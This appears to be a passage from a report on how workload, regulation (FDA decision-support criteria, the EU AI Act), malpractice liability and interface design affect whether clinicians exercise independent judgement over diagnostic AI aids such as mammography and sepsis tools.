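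Suppose a radiologist using an aid needs three minutes for a case when she agrees with its output. When she disagrees, she has to find last year's scan, look again and perhaps phone the referring doctor, so the case takes ten minutes. If she disagrees in one case in ten, she averages 3.7 minutes per case and can read about 130 cases in an eight-hour shift.

A manager sees that a typical case takes three minutes and plans for 160 cases per shift, which is 480 minutes of work. A clinician who disagrees with the advice at her usual rate, on 16 of those cases, would need 592 minutes, because each disagreement takes an extra seven minutes. To make up the 112 minutes, she can stay late, leave cases for the next shift, hurry every case, or stop disagreeing. Each disagreement she drops saves more time than two ordinary cases take, so this is the quickest way to catch up.

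The plan can go wrong even if the manager starts from the correct average. Suppose he sets the target at 130 cases per shift, and during a few busy months the radiologist goes from disagreeing with the aid in one case in 10 to one in 20. Her average drops to 3.35 minutes per case, and the department's records show that she can read 143 cases per shift. If he makes that the new target and she goes back to disagreeing as often as before, the work will take 49 minutes longer than the shift. He may also take the rise in her recorded agreement with the aid, from 90% to 95%, as a sign that the software has improved.

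The radiologist's use of the aid has become more determinative because her schedule no longer leaves time to disagree with it, even though nobody has told her to accept its output and the label and procedure are unchanged. Some of the objections she drops would have been mistaken, so dropping those may do no harm. But the earlier comparison of two radiologists with the same override rate showed that the benefit depends on which outputs she overrules, and she can't tell good objections from bad ones without taking the time to check.

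This account is an argument, and its numbers are invented. Experiments support parts of it, since Swaroop's volunteers followed more poor advice when a timer was running and the advice appeared with the puzzle. A direct test would need hospital records of how often radiologists changed an aid's output, and how long those cases took, before and after a department raised its targets.

### What reading volumes show

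The published workload figures don't provide that test, because they show how much reading a programme avoided but not how many cases each radiologist then had to read per hour. The 44% in MASAI comes from a randomised trial in Sweden. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* uses programme records from Denmark and reports that reader workload fell by 33.5% after the national programme introduced AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens.

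Programmes want to save reading time for good reasons. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in understaffed programmes who interpret hundreds of images a week, most without cancer. New guidelines that extend screening to more age groups will add to the work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* also gives the shortage of radiologists, in Norway, as part of its rationale.

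In a statement quoted by AJMC, Gommers suggested that radiologists could spend the time saved on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times for patients. Miranda Gómez expects more time for complex cases. Both would be benefits, but neither would give radiologists more time to read the mammograms that now have only one reader. If a programme used the saved time to cut posts instead, those mammograms could get even less time than before, and MASAI's results would no longer be a reliable guide to the programme's safety.

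### An experiment with a queue

The best experimental evidence on queues and reliance comes from a non-medical task. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) had people recommend jokes to simulated customers. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants.

Participants saw each customer's ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight other jokes for that customer. Snyder and colleagues varied how fast customers arrived and whether participants had a good algorithm, a worse one or none. In the busy condition, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Pay depended on how much customers liked the jokes and how long they waited for them, including time in the queue.

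Participants saw the algorithm's recommendation by pressing a button that also selected it. They could still change the choice before submitting it, but accepting it was easiest. A radiologist who opens a report that software has already filled in is in much the same position.

People used the algorithm's advice more when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. Compared with people working alone, those with the better algorithm made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly poorer recommendations. The extra reliance under load was therefore not always a mistake, and it may not have been one for the pathologists under a countdown either.

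The results on speed are more worrying for staff planning. *Algorithm Reliance* found that having an algorithm made people faster only when it was the good one and the queue was busy. In the other conditions, people took about as long as they would have without it, although they would have earned more by working faster. Where the algorithm did save time, people were especially quick in the later rounds, when they increasingly defaulted to its choice. If clinicians behave the same way, a department that expects AI to shorten each case may be relying on them to stop deliberating about its advice.

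Part of the rise in reliance may have come from learning. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, found that the effect of load grew over time because people who served more customers also got more feedback about the algorithm. The screen showed them how much they had earned from the last customer. A radiologist rarely finds out so quickly whether the aid was right, so she could come to rely on it under pressure without learning whether it is accurate enough to rely on.

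Most of the other differences from hospital work also make the result hard to apply there. A bad joke cost a few cents, and customers still waiting at the end of a five-minute round disappeared. The experiment is good evidence that a queue can increase reliance on software, but it can't show how large the effect would be among clinicians who fear missing a cancer.

### When disagreement needs permission

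Hospital rules can also make it harder to disagree with an alert. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a sepsis alert for a patient of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. But she said that hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol once a patient was flagged, and that she would need a physician's approval to override the alert.

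Under such a rule, a sepsis alert is an instruction for the nurse, even if its manufacturer sells it as advice to clinicians. If the nurse can reach a physician who has time to consider the case, the physician can still change the outcome, and the alert remains advisory for the hospital as a whole. On a busy night she may not be able to reach one, so the rule is most restrictive on the shifts when everyone has the least time to check.

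There is a reasonable argument for requiring approval, since a second opinion could stop a tired nurse from dismissing a correct warning.

Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert and 15 of them have sepsis, about the share that Tuttle and colleagues found at Tufts. A nurse correctly recognises 60 of the 85 false alarms and wrongly doubts two of the 15 true ones, so she is right in 60 of her 62 objections. If each call to a physician takes ten minutes and starting the protocol takes five, complying is always quicker. Complying protects the two patients she would have got wrong, but 60 others get tests, and possibly antibiotics, that she could see they didn't need. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how harmful those tests and treatments are compared with delaying treatment for the two patients with sepsis.

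The nurse also needs approval to override an alert but not to follow one, so the rule guards against mistaken overrides but not mistaken compliance. Fear of blame, which depends partly on how courts treat overrides, may add to the pressure to comply.

This evidence is testimony, and Beebe's account shows only how one nurse understood the rules at one hospital. It does not show how many hospitals have such rules or how often nurses comply against their judgement. Scientific American reports wider complaints from nurses, including members of the New York State Nurses Association who testified before the New York City Council, and describes how an imperfect sepsis model could become hospital policy. Epic replied that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its model, and that its second version performs better. Both claims could be true even if some nurses still follow alerts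 they believe are wrong. Hospitals could measure how often that happens by letting nurses record an objection when they comply, and could then check which of those patients had sepsis.

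## Who answers for the diagnosis

When an aid's output settles a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, the law usually looks first to the clinician who signed it. Regulators and courts picture a clinician who reads the output, considers the reasons for it and then makes up her own mind. That takes time, which the law mostly assumes she has. FDA's examples of software outside its device rules include a program that lists treatments for kidney failure. Its user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the list, but the guidance has no provision for checking that the doctors who use it do.

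### The four US criteria

In the US, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, which brings it under FDA's rules and often means a review before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of the definition. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
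2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

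Under the first criterion, software that reads medical images such as chest X-rays, mammograms or stroke scans is a device, even if the radiologist has plenty of time and checks everything it marks. So are programs that interpret heart tracings. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as she reviews and finalises it. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a device that FDA will oversee.

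The fourth criterion therefore matters most for software that works from notes, symptoms and test results, including many uses of language models. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) is the transcript of a public briefing in March, where an official said that a language model may meet the criterion if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis of its recommendations independently.

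### How time enters the fourth criterion

FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 recommends that manufacturers use the software or its labelling to state the product's purpose and intended users, list the patient information it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing from the record.

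In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its users have time to assess the evidence. It still fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't adequately show users which information it used, what kinds of cases its makers tested it on, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

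FDA also concludes that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the criterion, because automation bias increases in urgent situations, when the user doesn't have time to adequately consider other information. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, and so is a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements on a similar program that predicts such events over a longer period.

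FDA's guidance cites only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper for the claim that urgency increases automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, objects that the paper predates smartphones and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. The paper's age seems a weak objection, since later experiments also found that people relied more on automation under time pressure. But others, such as the luggage-screening study, did not, so FDA states the effect more firmly than the evidence allows. FDA's conclusion needs only the weaker claim that a person with very little time can't review the basis of a recommendation, which is hard to dispute.

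The rule on urgent decisions predates this guidance. In 2022, FDA placed it under the third criterion, and critics objected that the law contained no such rule. FDA has now moved the rule to the fourth criterion, and it reissued the January guidance within weeks to delete leftover references. Covington, another law firm, considers FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged.

FDA made a larger change to its treatment of single recommendations. The 2022 guidance in effect required software to offer a list of options. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It has not changed its reading of the law, under which such software still fails the third criterion. The old requirement could force manufacturers to pad a correct answer with poor alternatives, but clinicians choosing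 from a list had to at least compare its entries, and they can accept a single answer without comparing it to anything.

Covington points out that the guidance defines neither "clinically appropriate" nor "time critical". At the March briefing, FDA said that use in acute or intensive care does not by itself make software a device, and that some software predicting harm within 24 hours may still not count as one. FDA does not recommend specific usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis for the software's advice, but it may ask for test results if it doubts that they can.

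### An urgent decision and a busy clinic

The fourth criterion depends on how long the decision can wait, which a crowded ward doesn't change. FDA's guidance gives the example of a program that recommends either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon for patients with chronic back pain. That choice can wait, so FDA does not intend to enforce its rules on the program. If the patient has acute back pain after an accident, the same kind of program is a device that FDA oversees.

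Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients with chronic back pain in a day and needs five minutes to read the reasons behind each recommendation. Reading them all would take 100 minutes, or half of each appointment if her clinic allows ten minutes per patient. She will probably accept most recommendations without reading the reasons. The software's legal status stays the same, because its manufacturer intended her to review those reasons and gave her the information she needed to do so.

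FDA asks manufacturers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first, which could cut the five minutes to one. But its guidance is not binding, and it addresses manufacturers, who don't control how long appointments last. Software outside FDA's oversight may also reach a clinic without any regulator having tested its accuracy, which leaves the doctor's review as one of the few safeguards.

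### Human oversight in European law

European data-protection law describes the human role much as this report defines advisory use. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, cite official guidelines that apply this to decisions about access to health services. The guidelines require meaningful involvement by a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A radiologist who signs sixty drafts unread has the authority and competence but has not considered the data, so on a strict reading her signature would not count as meaningful involvement.

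The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

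Neither article sets a minimum time for a case. A court could decide that a hospital fails to support a radiologist if it gives her too little time to disagree, but such a ruling is unlikely soon because the duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

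The emphasis on awareness may also promise too much, since the trained physicians in Qazi's trial still accepted some wrong advice.

### Following wrong advice or overriding correct advice

In the US and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether a doctor breached the duty increasingly depends on what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, given the knowledge and resources available. In the US, lay jurors usually decide this after hearing experts from both sides, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed medical expert.

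A clinician who follows wrong advice can argue that the problem was probably hard to see, since the aid missed it too. The patient's lawyer can reply that the label included an instruction to check the advice. If she overrides correct advice, the lawyer has stronger evidence, because she dismissed a warning. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the stored images. She may have had a sound reason for rejecting the finding, but on a busy shift she may not have written it down.

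Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how potential jurors would judge these situations. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality that led to a patient's death. The 1,334 participants, all ordinary people, each read one of five versions of one case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or family.

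| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what she missed than when she had used no AI, by 17 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. When the AI had missed it too, its use neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt her. In these cases, using AI therefore added legal risk mainly when the radiologist rejected a correct warning.

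Some of this harshness is reasonable. If the software found the bleed, it was detectable, and the radiologist had a reason to look again. But jurors also know how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and are hard to convince that a specialist should be excused for missing it.

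Knowing the AI's error rate gives jurors some of the context they lack. In the versions where the AI had found the abnormality, some jurors learned that half of its positive findings were false. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, 50 of them wrongly. A radiologist rejects 45 of the false flags and, by mistake, five of the true ones. She is right in 90% of her rejections, but only the five wrong rejections can lead to a lawsuit over a missed finding. In the brain-bleed case, learning the error rate removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

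In the versions where the AI had also missed the abnormality, some jurors learned that only 1% of its negative results were wrong. This helped the radiologist too, presumably because jurors thought a bleed that such software missed was hard to find. The effects in the cancer case were smaller, and with about 136 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests that they could be due to chance.

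### Two readings instead of one

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow makes a difference. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it.

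The outcome was the same in both versions, but 106 of 142 jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist did a single reading, and 74 of 140 did when she did two. The second figure, 53%, is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when the radiologist worked without AI. The experiment can't show whether jurors valued the extra reading itself or her forming an opinion before the AI could influence it.

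Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading a scan twice takes longer, and that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower liability. This protection is therefore hardest to get when a radiologist has many scans waiting. Reading twice may also reduce her liability more than it helps her patients. In the mammography simulation with six radiologists, reading the scan before seeing the AI's advice barely reduced how often they accepted wrong advice. AJMC adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

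Baird worries that liability gives radiologists a reason to defer to AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A radiologist who orders another scan to be safe avoids that risk, but the patient bears the anxiety and discomfort. A short schedule also encourages her to accept the AI's flag, because explaining a rejection would take longer.

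### Does the pattern hold for treatment and outside the US?

An earlier experiment on treatment advice compares the two errors more directly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave US adults a case in which an AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient, so the doctor had either followed wrong advice or overridden correct advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where they included physicians because German courts depend on medical experts.

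| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

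The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.

The lowest score in each column is for a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. She both departed from usual care and ignored the AI, so it's unclear from that row alone which choice people minded. Comparing the average of the two "followed" rows with the average of the two "rejected" rows separates the two effects, because each pair includes one standard and one unusual dose. On this comparison, ratings were higher for following the AI than for rejecting it by 1.2 points among US adults in 2020, 0.4 in 2023, 0.2 among German adults and 0.5 among German physicians.

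Tacconelli and colleagues present the US result as a replication. The general pattern did recur, but the advantage of following the AI was only about a third as large as three years earlier. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in some other way. For German courts, the result for German physicians matters more. These physicians also favoured the doctor who followed the AI, so replacing jurors with experts might not remove the pressure to follow it.

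In all of these experiments, people judged a short written case without the expert testimony or discussion that a jury would have. There are few real verdicts to compare the results with, because most malpractice claims settle out of court. None of the experiments varied how busy the doctor was, so they don't show whether a jury would excuse a radiologist who had sixty scans waiting or conclude that she should have slowed down.

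### Blame without control

Some writers object that the law holds clinicians responsible for systems they can't control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for what the system did, despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the system. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025), in *Calibrating AI Reliance*, argue that society expects something superhuman of physicians, who must work out when to trust an AI and can be at fault for relying on it too much or too little.

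Holm and colleagues describe a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who is told by her department to use an AI for patients with chest pain. She believes the AI is more accurate than the average heart specialist. For one patient, it gives a 76% chance of condition A, 13% of condition B and 11% for a group of rarer conditions. The patient's symptoms fit A, so she starts the treatment for A. But the patient has one of the rarer conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. Under ordinary principles, she is negligent if an emergency specialist would have decided correctly, but they argue that her working conditions and instructions set her up to make the mistake.

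The percentages make responsibility even harder to assign. If the AI's estimates are accurate, 24 of every 100 such patients have something other than A, so the AI may have worked as designed. The patient needed someone to rule out the rarer conditions before giving a risky drug. The doctor could have done that with more time, and a department guideline could have required it.

The reply is that patients are safer when a particular person is responsible. That person has a reason to check the diagnosis carefully, and the patient has somebody to ask for an explanation. If nobody is responsible, the doctor can blame the software, its maker can blame the hospital's settings, and the hospital can blame the doctor. Holm and colleagues themselves accept that a professional who acts on obviously flawed advice can be negligent.

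This is a good argument for naming somebody, but it works only if that person can act on the responsibility. Fear of a lawsuit can make a radiologist more careful, but it can't give her more time. A hospital could name the clinician as responsible for checking the output and a manager as responsible for leaving enough time to check it. That would keep the benefit of naming somebody and meet much of Elish's objection.

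Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European survey reported in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### What hospitals and manufacturers owe

English law offers a patient several ways to claim, which Holm and colleagues set out. Each depends on something different.

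| | What they control | Basis of a claim | Main difficulty for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to accept the output | Negligence, with the hospital liable as her employer | Other competent clinicians might have accepted it too |
| Hospital | Software, procedures and staffing | Failure to provide a safe system of care | Finding out how the hospital had organised the work |
| Manufacturer | Design, training data and instructions | Negligence or a defective product | Showing that the error was foreseeable or the product defective |

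The hospital's duty to provide a safe system of care fits workload problems best. In the earlier example, a manager's target leaves a radiologist no time to disagree with the software. If she stops disagreeing and misses a cancer as a result, her signature is on the report, but the target is part of the cause. The patient would need staffing records to show this, and may never learn that they matter. A hospital may also be at fault if it keeps using outdated software when a more accurate and affordable product is available.

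Claims against manufacturers are harder. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient doesn't have to prove negligence but must show that the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong answer doesn't prove that. Holm and colleagues imagine two programs that each identify 97% of patients with a certain cancer. The programs will probably miss different patients, so the first isn't defective just because the second would have caught a particular case. A patient has a better chance if the software regularly fails for an identifiable group, for example because its training data included too few people from that group.

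The manufacturer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. When Holm and colleagues wrote, it was unclear in some countries whether software counted as a product. The EU has since adopted a directive that expressly counts software as a product, and it applies to products sold from December 2026.

Some jurisdictions also consider whether a professional stands between the product and the patient. Labelling the software as advisory can then help the manufacturer in court, even if clinicians have no time to treat it as advice. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review, found that courts in healthcare cases were reluctant to hold developers liable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2025) argues that the law must now address liability across clinicians, developers,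 manufacturers and hospitals, but notes that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error.

### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues propose compensating patients without deciding who was to blame. Under a no-fault scheme, a fund pays if the outcome was both unexpected and harmful, and nobody has to establish why the software erred or why the doctor believed it. Sweden and Denmark have such schemes. New Zealand's dates from 1974 and covers all personal injury, so injured patients receive payments but cannot sue for damages. The money for medical injuries comes from a levy on earners and from general taxation.

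Holm and colleagues think accurate AI makes the proposal more attractive. As the software improves, it becomes more reasonable for doctors to follow its advice, and harder for patients to prove negligence when that advice is wrong. Fewer patients would be harmed, but those who were would be less likely to receive compensation.

The usual objection is cost, because many more patients would qualify. Deciding what counts as unexpected is also difficult. At the rate in the AI group of the MASAI trial, about 1,550 women per million screened would have a cancer diagnosed after a normal result. Some of these cancers would have been visible on the mammogram and others would have grown later, and every screening programme expects some. The fund would need a rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and its experts might end up asking whether a competent reader would have seen the tumour, which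 is close to the question a court asks now.

Holm and colleagues suggest that a compensation scheme could start with AI errors and perhaps expand later. Someone would then have to decide whether the AI had made the error. If a radiologist misses a shadow that the software also failed to mark, the record may show only her oversight. Her patient might have to sue, while another patient with the same injury could apply to the fund because the software had given an explicit wrong answer.

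Critics also say that a scheme without blame weakens the incentive to avoid mistakes. Holm and colleagues would let the fund recover money from manufacturers whose design or production caused the harm, and patients could still sue a clinician who had clearly breached her duty. They propose no similar charge for a hospital that leaves its staff too little time to check the software. The fund would pay patients sooner, and radiologists might disagree with the AI more freely, but without such a charge the hospital would have no new reason to change its targets. The fund could charge hospitals according to how often their patients are injured, though it would have to adjust for how sick those patients were to begin with.

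## Ways to keep the clinician's judgement in the decision

To help clinicians correct a diagnostic aid's errors, a hospital can change what appears on the screen, how it trains them or how it organises their work. A useful change leads clinicians to catch a larger share of the aid's errors without rejecting more of its correct output. It must also be quick enough for them to keep doing on a busy shift, and few researchers have tested whether they do.

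### Answering before seeing the advice

The most direct measure is to have the clinician record her own answer before the software shows its output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it.

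The most reliable results concern findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. Radiologists who answered first corrected 66% of the AI's errors on these findings, and the others corrected 62%, a difference well within the margin of error. Those who answered first also rejected more of the AI's correct output, 6% compared with 4%. If the AI was wrong on 6% of these findings, as it was across the whole set, the final error rate would be 7.7% for radiologists who answered first and 6.0% for the others, the same as for the AI alone.

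The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output hardly used it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that differed from the AI's. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, but individual averages ranged from about one minute to over six, so a study of 19 people could easily miss a real difference in time.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases better when they saw a language model's answer before or after giving their own. Those who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's answer. The difference between the final scores was not significant. Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for seeing the model's answer first, and the gap grew to 92 seconds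 when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. The researchers did not plant errors in the model's output, so the trial can't show whether either order helps physicians catch more of them.

Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and Everett and colleagues noticed that its supposedly independent analysis seemed to lean towards those answers. Agreement from such an analysis is weak evidence. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to withhold the clinician's answer from the software as well as the software's answer from the clinician.

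*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies in which radiologists read lung CT scans alone and then consulted software. Reading this way took 78 seconds longer per scan than reading without software, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 58 seconds less to 213 seconds more.

Swaroop's study is the only test of reading order under load described so far. Answering before seeing the aid's advice helped hurried volunteers resist poor advice, but it took longer. It barely helped in the mammography simulation with six radiologists. However, answering first also gives the hospital the clinician's initial judgement, which it needs to measure the aid's influence.

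### Prompts that force a pause or a reason

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before accepting advice. Fogliato and colleagues describe software that shows its advice only on request, and software that loads slowly while the user works on the problem. In earlier experiments, such designs improved people's performance and reduced their reliance on AI, but people took longer. A busy clinician may also use the enforced pause to attend to a different patient.

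Software can prompt clinicians to give a reason for their decision, but the effect depends on which decisions trigger the prompt. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient. Overriding already takes her more work than accepting, and a prompt that appears only when she disagrees adds to that work.

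Asking radiologists to explain every decision, not just disagreements with the advice, would be fairer but slower. If each reason takes 15 seconds to type and a radiologist disagrees in ten of 100 cases, explaining the disagreements takes two and a half minutes, and explaining every decision takes 25. A hospital could ask about a random tenth of the acceptances, which would add about two minutes. Even then, a typed reason such as "looks benign" doesn't prove that the radiologist checked the image.

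### A warning light for a language model's advice

Qazi's team followed its trial of flawed ChatGPT advice with a trial of a possible remedy, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

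Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw a behavioural nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on three language models' average confidence in it. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

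Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those was about 15 points. However, the score covers all of a physician's reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors. The trial also can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the reminder.

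The light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the three models had a fair chance of recognising them. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models may well make the same one, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model that ChatGPT-5.1 runs on. A shared mistake could then get a green light, and the green light would make the mistake more convincing.

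A coloured light takes only a moment to read, so the nudge should add little time to cases with a green light. But a red light helps only if the physician then does more work. Participants had about 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, and no group had less time. The trial is good evidence that a warning helps doctors who have time to act on it.

### Heatmaps

In the mammography simulation with six radiologists, the researchers had moved 30% of the AI's suggested BI-RADS ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. In the last round, they also tested an explanation of the AI's advice by showing the radiologists heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI.

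| Wrong advice followed | AI's rating alone | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists, advice first | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| All radiologists, advice first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| All radiologists, own reading first | 33.9% | 17.2% |

AuntMinnieEurope reports that the heatmaps helped the least experienced radiologists most, but nearly one in five manipulated ratings still misled radiologists. Even among the most experienced, about one in six did. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have misread the heatmaps, given too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence, or relied on mental shortcuts under time pressure.

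The large fall among the least experienced comes from two people, who went from 25 mistakes to 12 with 60 readings between them. Everyone used the heatmaps last, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers also changed the ratings. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, each heatmap came from a model that had originally given a different answer, and a mismatch between heatmap and rating could have exposed the manipulation. But when a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap shows the area that led to it, which may make the mistake look reasonable.

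An explanation could also help with the opposite failure, ignoring good advice. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a Danish trial of software that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software was more sensitive than the dispatchers, yet its alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests they recognised. Hildt suggests that the dispatchers may have distrusted alerts that came without a reason, although the software's many false alarms could also explain their response. Nobody has tested whether an explanation would have changed that response, and a dispatcher with a caller on the line would have only seconds to read one.

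### Displaying uncertainty and choosing when to show advice

Dratsch has suggested, according to RSNA, that software should show the probability of each output. In Fogliato's study, veterinary radiologists saw the AI's confidence in every finding as a percentage, with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Among those who saw the AI's output from the start, 48% identified a finding when the AI's confidence was between 60% and 65%, compared with 20% when it was just below 60%. Because the confidence levels were almost the same, the triangle seems to have influenced them far more than the percentage did. Among radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's output, the shares were 40% and 25%.

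A probability is therefore unlikely to help much if the software also marks results on one side of a threshold. Removing the marks would leave the radiologist with 33 percentages to interpret for each image, which is a lot on a busy shift.

Software could instead show its advice only in selected cases, for example when its confidence score is high. This would hide its least reliable advice. But the radiologist has to be able to tell whether the software found nothing or had a result too uncertain to show. Otherwise, she may take a blank screen as reassurance.

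Another option is to show advice only when it conflicts with the clinician's own reading. In breast screening, AI can act as one of two independent readers, and radiologists review any disagreements in a step called arbitration. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study replaced one radiologist with AI, cancer detection did not fall but arbitration rose by 38%.

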